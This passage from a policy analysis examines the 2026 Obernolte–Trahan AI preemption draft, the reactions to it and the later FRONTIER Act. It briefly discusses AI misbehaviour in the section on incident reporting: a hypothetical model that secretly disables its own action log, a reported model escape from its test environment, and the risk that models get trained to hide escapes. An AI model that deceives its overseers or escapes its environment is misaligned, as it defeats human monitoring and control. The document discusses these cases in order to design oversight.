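The government was also reviewing new models before the framework existed. The June 12 export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 also covered its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic worked with officials on the security of both models before offering them again. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials cleared a wider release on July 8. Google said later in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

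The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the program voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been justified but objects that officials could favor allies or punish critics in secret. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review restrictions on models.

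The order's promise not to require licenses offers little protection because it limits only what the order itself authorizes, and the export controls are based on other laws. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The June draft would not have limited the use of export controls either.

The administration finished the framework by August 1 but chose not to publish it. The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. Even when things are unclassified, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." On August 4 officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026),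 companies that were not invited still did not know its contents, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

This secrecy weakened the program, because a company is unlikely to volunteer for a process whose rules it can't read. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported this worry within the industry. Fortune (2026) quoted a broader objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also attacked the June draft: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

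Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right was also asking for the framework's publication, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

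### The White House and the June draft

The White House does not appear to have taken a public position on the June draft. Zweifel-Keegan mentioned rumors that the White House had worked with Obernolte on the bill's priorities, but he could not tell how closely they worked or which White House priorities the text reflected.

The administration had reason to like the draft's limits on state AI laws, because Trump had sought such limits since 2025. But it might have objected to the compulsory audits and daily fines that would have replaced voluntary cooperation. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised to lead in AI "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation".

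## Responses in June and July 2026

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, House Democrats' working group on AI, rejected the June draft on the day it came out. In its *STATEMENT* (2026), the group thanked Obernolte and Trahan for a bipartisan effort but wrote that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as the basis for productive talks. Software trade groups welcomed the draft. The unions, consumer groups and child-safety groups that responded opposed it, nearly always because of its limit on state law.

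| Position on the June draft | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Support | BSA and ITI, trade groups for software and technology companies |
| Support, with changes | NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses; the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank |
| Possible starting point | Brett Guthrie, Republican chairman of House Energy and Commerce |
| Oppose as written, open to a narrower version | Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI; the advocacy group Public Knowledge |
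| Oppose | The House Democratic commission; more than 200 state legislators; unions, including the American Federation of Teachers; the consumer group Public Citizen; the Alliance for Secure AI |

### Whether states would give up too much

On June 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter in which legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the limit on state law. The signers included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed the letter, as did ten legislators from South Dakota.

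They argued that states should not lose powers just when the technology is changing fastest. They cited social media as a warning, writing that letting Silicon Valley write its own rules had left families unprotected. They also listed chatbots that recommend self-harm, AI that copies artists' work, and data centers that strain the power grid. The draft would have left states free to act on much of this, because they could still regulate a chatbot once people could use it, and section 121 does not address where companies build data centers.

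According to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, attorneys general from 36 states and territories had made a similar case in late 2025, arguing that broad preemption would slow their response to new risks. They do not appear to have sent a joint letter about the June draft. The draft would at least have let them enforce the federal duties.

Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, Roll Call reported. A federal ceiling, unlike a floor, prevents states from adding stricter rules. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, used the same metaphor in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). She also called the draft an "AI amnesty" and argued that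 it required less oversight than California and New York already did, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*.

That last claim is mostly wrong for the largest developers. Neither state requires audits, and the draft would have required two a year. Bullock adds that the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. He writes that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies California's law with a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safeguards, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The ceiling objection is much stronger when applied to future state laws.

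Trahan told Hendrix that she had spent years fighting for the kind of state accountability measures that critics feared losing. She said that general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would survive, and that existing lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI could proceed. She answered the objection that nobody could separate a model from the products built on it by saying that many laws already treat developers and deployers differently, and that the European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models.

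The European comparison supports her argument less than it seems to. When a law divides duties between two kinds of company, an unclear line between them is workable because one of them has a duty whichever side a case falls on. Under the draft, a state rule on the wrong side of the line would stop applying.

Civil rights groups objected that the draft contains no federal protection against discrimination by AI. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that faulty systems could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care, Route Fifty reported. The ACLU said the ban on state laws might also cover antidiscrimination requirements. The draft would leave in place general civil rights laws and most rules on how employers and lenders use AI. But the sponsors could not easily have added a federal protection. Zweifel-Keegan writes that bias in AI models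 had become "anathema to Republican regulators", so a section on it might have lost the draft its Republican support.

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen asked why anyone should trust Congress to regulate AI, since it had failed to pass strong laws on children's online safety or data privacy. Trahan cited the same failures as a reason to act now, before the largest companies set the rules themselves. She agreed that the lack of a federal privacy law was "unacceptable" and said that was why the draft relies on state privacy laws. Her argument justifies a federal law, but it does not show that the law has to stop states from legislating, except as a political concession to Republicans.

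Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the preemption illegitimate "as a democratic matter" at a press conference hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. She argued that people must be able to govern themselves as the technology changes. This goes too far, because Congress is also elected and displaces state law in many fields. Even a conservative children's advocate who was wary of the White House's plans called federal preemption "a normal part of our constitutional order" in a Politico report, *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026).

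### The threat of lawsuits

On June 18, a coalition of more than 130 groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject the whole draft (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The coalition included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media, the Consumer Federation of America and the Writers Guild of America West.

The groups liked some of the draft, including its funding for standards and training and its transparency rules for large developers. But in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they described the ban on state laws as the main part of the proposal and the rest as "wrapping," and wrote that Congress could pass the parts they liked separately.

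A week later, the House Science Committee unanimously approved its separate CAISI bill with no preemption attached, which partly supported them. But that bill had no compulsory audits or fines, which Republicans would have been much less likely to accept without a limit on state law. Bullock writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to preemption, but Trahan said her negotiations with Obernolte had not started with preemption.

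The coalition also argued that development and deployment can't be separated in practice, because only training can stop a model from behaving dangerously. It said that companies, in their own safety frameworks, treat filters added after training as "a thin last line of defense". This argument, like the similar one from Americans for Responsible Innovation, is overstated, because a company could still satisfy many state laws with filters and other safeguards outside the model. The coalition also cited a California bill, AB 1064, that would have kept certain risky AI systems away from children. Critics said the bill would force companies to change how they train and evaluate models. The coalition presented this criticism as an industry tactic, but its footnote cites a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

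Some of its examples of laws in danger are weaker than others. They include rules in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require a self-driving car to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely after a failure before it may operate. But those rules govern the use of a car on public roads, which the draft leaves to the states.

The coalition's best argument is that preemption could discourage states from enforcing their AI laws, however a court would rule. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," the groups wrote. AI companies could claim that almost any state AI law regulates development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to bring a case.

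Something like this had just happened in Colorado. Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom, who favors a single federal standard, describes the case in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), though he does not draw that lesson. xAI sued on April 9 to block the Colorado AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement. The legislature then replaced the act before any court had held a trial. The lawsuit was not the only cause, since Colorado politicians had wanted to rewrite the act for some time.

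Trahan replied that she would fix any real ambiguity that threatened consumer or civil rights law, and that the three-year limit would correct anything the drafters got wrong. Clearer wording would reduce the number of lawsuits, but the time limit would not, because a company only needs to delay a state law for three years. Readers were already confused about what the ban covered. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, while Trahan's office listed it among the laws the draft would "federalize".

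### Whether the federal duties go far enough

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety organization, praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control, and supported the use of independent auditors. But he told Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," and that states had done far more on children's safety and consumer protection.

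The Demand Progress coalition complained that the draft would not force any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. This description of the draft is close to correct, since neither auditors nor CAISI could block a release. Branch warned in the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the new duties would be "just words on paper".

Trahan invited critics of the audit and transparency rules to name the additional policies they wanted, and promised to consider them seriously. She said she would not accept measures open to challenge under the First Amendment, or bad policy "dressed up as accountability." She also told Hendrix that the draft was "not the one AI framework to rule them all" and that she expected Congress to keep legislating on frontier AI while the preemption was in force.

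Bullock gave the fullest defense of the federal half of the draft. He thought AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, he argued, the federal government would have to do most of the regulating, because states lack the resources and the constitutional role. He said it should start immediately because it couldn't acquire the experts and experience in a few months. He answered the Democratic commission's complaint that the draft did not meet the moment by asking which bill did. He thought most of the federal alternatives were notable mainly for being inoffensive.

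He still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal deal that stopped states from doing so could leave the country with its 2026 rules long after advances in AI models had made them outdated, even if the rules were good at first. He also doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signaled skepticism about AI safety, would make the audits a priority.

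The safety groups seem more open to negotiation than their stated opposition suggests. Bullock predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community and some child-safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if the ban clearly displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge took a similar position. It warned that the ban would block even light state rules on transparency and evaluation, according to Capitol Releases, but offered to work with the sponsors on a better version.

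### Workers and the unions' "hard no"

Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". In a joint statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, they called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense and said it would block responsible state laws. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also criticized its preemption of state laws.

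Trahan, whose father was a union ironworker, replied that labor "is not a monolith" and that her office was talking to all parts of it. She described the draft's workforce title as "a labor argument, not a chamber of commerce argument", because workers would learn when they had lost their jobs to AI and the government would get the data it needs before reforming taxes or the safety net.

The two sides mostly did not address each other's arguments. The unions objected to losing state laws, and better statistics do not make up for that. Trahan could have given a better answer from the draft's text, which would let states regulate how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people, though states would lose the power to regulate how developers build those tools.

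### Whether audits would burden developers

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice supported the general effort and the provisions on education and jobs. He objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that could expose companies' trade secrets and private records. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation called the draft one of the most serious federal attempts yet at a national AI framework. Maldonado approved of licensed auditors but insisted that Congress get the details right.

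The trade-secret worry is reasonable, but the draft partly addresses it. Developers could impose narrow confidentiality rules on their auditors, and the public could not request the audit reports. Hedger's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Public Citizen's claim that "Big Tech is celebrating" the draft. Large technology companies had an obvious interest in the limit on state law, but one of their trade groups disliked what the draft required in return.

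A common objection to rules like these is that they favor the biggest companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. If two audits a year cost a developer $10 million in fees and staff time, that would be 1.7 percent of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue and 0.03 percent for one with $30 billion. The draft would not require audits of companies with revenue of $500 million or less, and Trahan told Hendrix that the sponsors were still deciding on the threshold. The largest companies would keep some advantage above any threshold, though the cost of audits seems modest next to that of training a frontier model.

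### Whether the draft left too many state laws standing

Others thought the draft would displace too few state laws. In March, the White House had asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", whether they concern building AI or using it. Politico reported that on June 8 officials discussed a different preemption package with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, which had all expressed interest in replacing state laws with a single set of federal rules. The draft would have left the companies with separate state rules on chatbots, hiring tools, deepfakes and many other subjects.

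Jung called this a compromise on scope and timing, and a "softer touch" than other Republican proposals. But he thought a patchwork of state laws seemed inevitable because Congress was unlikely to act. Companies disagreed about how broad the ban should be. According to Jung, Anthropic argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases decided in the states' favor.

Obernolte had supported the much broader moratorium of 2025, so the narrower ban was a concession. His spokesperson told the Daily Signal that he wanted Congress to carry out the White House framework through several bills, with protections for children in separate legislation (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Trahan described state control over deployment and use as her red line throughout the negotiations, so a broader ban would have lost her support.

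### Why two parties' sponsors did not bring two parties' votes

The draft was a compromise between six members, and neither party had agreed to be bound by it. Broadband Breakfast wrote that the draft had institutional weight because Obernolte chaired the House Republican Policy Committee. Bullock saw no sign that either sponsor had the support of party leaders.

Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the Democratic commission and ranked fourth among House Democrats, complained that the sponsors had not built consensus before the release, according to Legis1 (2026). In Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026), he said the draft missed too many issues and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year. Trahan replied that a discussion draft is how one builds consensus. That is partly fair, but Lieu's commission had already spent months consulting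 its own allies and had little reason to start again from someone else's text.

By July, Lieu sounded closer to Trahan. He said a ceiling on state laws would need "a very strong federal standard", almost the same condition Trahan had set, in an interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). He added that any ceiling seemed "a little dangerous" because nobody knew what AI would look like in two or three years. His co-chair Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was less open to a deal. Jung quotes her as denouncing "any and all efforts" to preempt the states.

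Trahan also faced pressure in Massachusetts. Americans for Responsible Innovation had started running advertisements against preemption there days before the draft's release. On June 17, local groups including Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and chapters of the progressive network Indivisible asked her to reconsider, Axios reported. State Senator Michael Moore warned that the draft could weaken the state's consumer protections. Many Democrats also had a reason to wait, because if they won the House in November, their own framework would probably replace hers, with fewer concessions on preemption, Axios noted.

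Republicans were also divided. In March, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen had promised to act on the White House framework, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). When the draft came out, Johnson said he had not reviewed it and that the House would take up AI legislation once there was consensus on a package. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, criticized the White House's separate effort as an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

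Roy's opposition was serious because Republicans held the House so narrowly that their 2025 tax package had passed by a single vote. If a few conservatives voted with him, the draft would need a fair number of Democratic votes, and Lieu, the chair of the Democratic caucus, opposed it. In the Senate, it would need 60 votes.

Hendrix cites a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Johns Hopkins study, which Lieu's office also mentions, found that nearly 80 percent of respondents favored guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy. Neither figure measures support for preemption, because people who want more regulation may want federal law to replace state laws or may want both federal and state laws.

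### What observers expected that summer

Broadband Breakfast gave the draft "daunting odds" on the day of its release, but called it the Republicans' most viable route to federal AI rules before the midterm elections. But four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with Marsha Blackburn over a package that would pair preemption with children's safety, and concluded that the Obernolte–Trahan draft was not the likely vehicle in this Congress. Trahan thought Blackburn's effort sounded partisan and had no chance of passing.

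Trahan was more hopeful about her own draft. On June 9 she told reporters that "something needs to happen this year" but declined to guess how long it would take, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). No committee had scheduled a hearing, and the August recess was approaching.

Most outside forecasts stayed pessimistic. ArentFox Schiff suggested treating the draft as a "conversation starter". Jung called Congress gridlocked, and Bullock expected opposition from both parties. Obernolte planned to go ahead with several separate bills because the draft fell under so many committees.

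The most encouraging response for the sponsors came from Guthrie, whose committee would handle the frontier AI provisions and who, unlike them, had the power to schedule a markup. On July 1 he said that Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year and that Obernolte and Trahan's proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*).

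## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 and what it changed

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte, Trahan and the four other sponsors introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

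The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long, compared with 269 for the June draft. It would displace fewer state laws, but with no end date. It would also let the commerce secretary make a company stop developing or using a dangerous model, a power that the June draft did not include.

### A narrower ban on state law, with no end date

The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of any AI model. Section 9 of the US House of Representatives bill bars them from regulating AI developers on only three subjects:

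- what developers disclose about catastrophic risk and how they manage it;
- outside audits, certification and registration related to that risk;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and businesses deploy and use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases and use of AI.

Most of the close cases under the June draft are no longer close under the FRONTIER Act. California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, so it would almost certainly survive. California's watermark law, Colorado's rule on documents for buyers of decision tools, and Texas's ban on building systems for illegal deepfakes would almost certainly survive too. California's protections for AI whistleblowers also fall outside the three subjects.

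Section 9 may even leave states their strictest tool, a ban on unreasonably risky releases like the one in New York's original RAISE Act, though the sponsors probably meant to remove it. The section blocks state requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports. A release ban requires none of these, so section 9 does not clearly block it. Companies could still argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole.

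The part on incident reports is broader than the rest because it covers safety incidents involving AI models of any size, even those with no link to catastrophe. If a state required chatbot companies to report conversations that preceded a user's suicide, the exception for minors would keep the rule in force for children. To apply it to adults, the state would have to argue that it was regulating the company for running a chatbot rather than for developing a model.

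The bill also leaves unclear whether it would displace the three existing state frontier laws. Under Section 9, states may not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But "new" could mean "passed after this bill", in which case the bill would preempt only later laws. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as preempting new state rules. The drafting history gives that reading some support, because the June draft also forbade states to "continue in effect" their existing laws, and the July bill drops those words. If "new" instead means "beyond what federal law requires", the bill would preempt the existing laws wherever they go further. Congress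 could settle the matter by naming the three statutes.

The ban would last until Congress repealed it. The sponsors removed the expiry dates from the federal duties too, so Congress could no longer renew the ban while letting the duties lapse. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, warns that the ban could still outlive the disclosure duties if a court struck them down, for example as compelled speech, because nothing in the bill would end the ban along with them. This is a realistic danger because courts usually try to keep the valid parts of a statute. Adding a sentence to the bill that ties the ban to the duties would remove the danger.

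The bill still lacks a transition rule. If it preempts the three state laws, they would stop applying on the day of enactment, up to a year before large developers had to publish the framework the bill requires.

### Three tiers, measured over 36 months

The June draft classified developers by the previous year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue floor for basic duties and adds a test based on AI development spending. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said this would focus the bill on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spare startups.

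| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Release reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed IVO |

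To enter a higher tier, a company and its affiliates must together meet both tests. The company checks its totals on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company no longer waits until January to move up. Once it qualifies as large or very large, it has at least 90 days to meet the main new duties.

The next table applies both texts to five invented companies, each of which has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

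| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with no product | $0 | $0 | $12 billion | No duties | Basic duties |
| Young lab with early sales | $30 million | $60 million | $1.5 billion | No duties | Large |
| Software company | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $400 million | Large | Basic duties |
| Growing AI company | $3 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | Large | Large |
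| Market leader | $30 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large |

The research lab would have to report a theft of its model's weights, which the June draft did not require. But it would not need a safety framework or an audit, despite spending $12 billion. King would close this gap by letting either revenue or spending put a company in the top tier. That seems right, since a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

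The growing AI company counts as "large" under both texts, but the July text narrows the audit. The June draft would have made the company hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check only whether it followed its own plan. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier.

Spending counts if it goes to developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants record it. The bill does not specify how to divide the cost of a data center that both trains models and serves customers, and that division could decide the tier of a company whose spending is near $10 billion.

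The threshold for a frontier model remains 10^26 operations. The typeset copy on Trahan's website shows it as "10✖26", which would mean 260, but this is a typesetting error, since a second copy of the bill in the same file and the sponsors' summary both have 10^26.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower any of them. It would have to review them at least every two years. This improves on the June draft in one way, since under that text only Congress could change the thresholds. But King points out that better training methods could let a developer reach the same abilities with less computing. Suppose such methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year. After two years, a model as capable as the ones in the table would need:

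2 × 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

That model would be just as dangerous, but the bill would no longer cover it. The department must set each threshold to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, which it could not do in this case. King would let the threshold go up or down and would also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

### A yearly compliance audit and a separate IVO assessment

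The June draft gave licensed auditors two jobs, checking compliance and judging whether safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act separates them.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no license. Much of this section closely follows the Illinois statute, including its rules on auditors' independence.

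Very large developers would need both that audit and an IVO's assessment of whether their frameworks and safeguards kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO would report every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO seven more to judge whether that response was adequate.

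King compares the compliance audit to a quick check that a student's essay answers the question, and the IVO's work to judging whether the essay's argument is sound. Splitting the work this way would also reduce the demand for licensed auditors, of whom there are almost none yet.

Several changes repair problems in the June text:

- **Publication.** Developers would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of every compliance audit and regular IVO report. The June draft kept individual audit reports from the public.
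- **Total risk.** The IVO would no longer judge mitigation separately for each route to catastrophe. The bill compares a model's benefits with its overall risk, so three moderate dangers could together outweigh them.
- **Revoking licenses.** An IVO could keep its license after a model it assessed proved unsafe if it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored.
- **Missed deadlines.** A developer that failed to answer an urgent supplemental report could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

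Developers still would not have to make every correction an IVO recommended, although regulations could require some of them. The FRONTIER Act also keeps the IVO's broad immunity from lawsuits but drops the stray reference to a vaccine "countermeasure". The immunity does not cover firms that do only compliance audits.

IVO assessments now have no fixed start date. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. This avoids a problem in the June draft, which might have required companies to hire licensed auditors before any existed. But if the Commerce Department never issued a license, the duty would never begin, and states still could not require such assessments themselves.

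The split has left some inconsistencies in the text. One provision lets officials see only a redacted copy of a compliance audit, while another requires the developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The list of finable violations cites the subsection on state attorneys general when it should probably cite the next one, on keeping records.

### An under secretary with no budget

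The June draft would have put CAISI in charge of the system, with $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position it creates in a single line of its definitions.

The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. It also notes that the bill provides no money and no special hiring powers. The office could collect fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers.

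The official would nevertheless have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations after public comment:

1. minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks;
2. rules for licensing and supervising IVOs;
3. criteria for deciding which changes to a model or a framework trigger new disclosures.

The office would also have to open its channels for incident and risk reports by then. Even a well-funded agency might miss these deadlines, and the bill sets no date for appointing the person who must meet them.

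The minimum requirements for frameworks, which the June draft left optional, could stop a company from satisfying the law with a page of generalities.

The June draft would have made CAISI both a testing partner and a regulator, which is a good argument for leaving it out. The FRONTIER Act puts enforcement in a different office and drops the June draft's confidentiality clause. King favors this division, in which CAISI supplies trusted testing methods, but he wants Congress to fund the center generously. The House Science Committee's separate CAISI bill provides no money for the new under secretary.

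Large developers would have to register with the office every year and name their main owners, an idea from New York's law. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The office would publish the list of registered companies.

### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft would not have let any federal official stop a release simply because a model was too dangerous.

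The secretary would have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, except in an emergency. The table shows the longest timetable for a company that contests an order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
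| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it on a fresh finding |

The government would have to justify the order at the hearing. A company could not ask a court to review the evidence until the secretary issued a final order, so a model could be unavailable for about six weeks before a judge considered whether it was dangerous. The court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Constitutional challenges could start before the final order. The secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

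Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would be less effective for a model whose weights were already public, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

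The legal test is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Read literally, the danger has to exist now, but the disaster need not be close. The secretary also does not have to weigh the model's benefits. The test could therefore allow an order against a model with a small but real chance of helping someone build a biological weapon next year. If Congress wants that power, it should say so plainly rather than rely on a circular definition.

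Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to June, when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. A company could sue over an action that bypassed section 8. But officials could still impose export controls for another stated reason, such as keeping a military advantage over China, and courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

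An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, down from seven days in the June draft, even if the developer had followed the audit rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this early warning covers only the largest developers. For other developers, the secretary would depend on incident reports, and the bill gives the office receiving them no power to demand documents or question witnesses. The analysis recommends an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash.

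### Changed definitions and the duty on internal use

The FRONTIER Act expands the definition of catastrophic risk by adding cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help develop. This closes most of the gap that the June draft left for human-directed cyberattacks. The definition is narrower in other respects, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, as under California's law, and falls in share prices do not count as property damage.

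Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the House draft. The 72 hours would start when they had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. The 24-hour deadline for alerting law enforcement to a threat to life would stay the same.

The bill adds two types of reportable incident from California's list: harm from a catastrophe and deception by a model. Suppose a model doing routine programming for its developer secretly switches off the log of its own actions. The developer would have to report this if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception. The bill also removes the June draft's very broad category for failed safeguards.

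*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did that month. The exemption for tests applies only to deception, which supports that reading. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the institute wants Congress to do so. The institute also warns that mandatory reports could reward a company for training a model to hide its escapes, as well as for training it not to attempt them.

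The FRONTIER Act deletes the June draft's requirement that large developers explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Developers must still explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and must now send the government a confidential summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months.

For the largest companies, this is probably a gain, because an IVO would also assess their internal use. It is less clearly a gain for the growing AI company in the table above, whose compliance auditor would check only what was in its framework. That framework might include little about what happens after a model goes into internal use. The under secretary could restore the missing item through the minimum requirements.

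The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay its public release report when it gives partners early access under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, provided it sends the report to the government first. The June draft had no such exception.

### Reactions, and what became of the June criticisms

On the day the new bill came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned against the June draft, called the bill an improvement. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the limit on state law and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

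The second objection is hard to answer, because the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower section. Employees could report incidents through the confidential channel open to the public, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it. The reason for the omission may be procedural. A Trahan release, Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*, describes the bill as an updated version of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft, and the whistleblower section relied on the Labor Department, which could have brought in another committee. Even if so, the omission is serious, because outsiders seldom learn of a broken safety promise unless an employee tells them.

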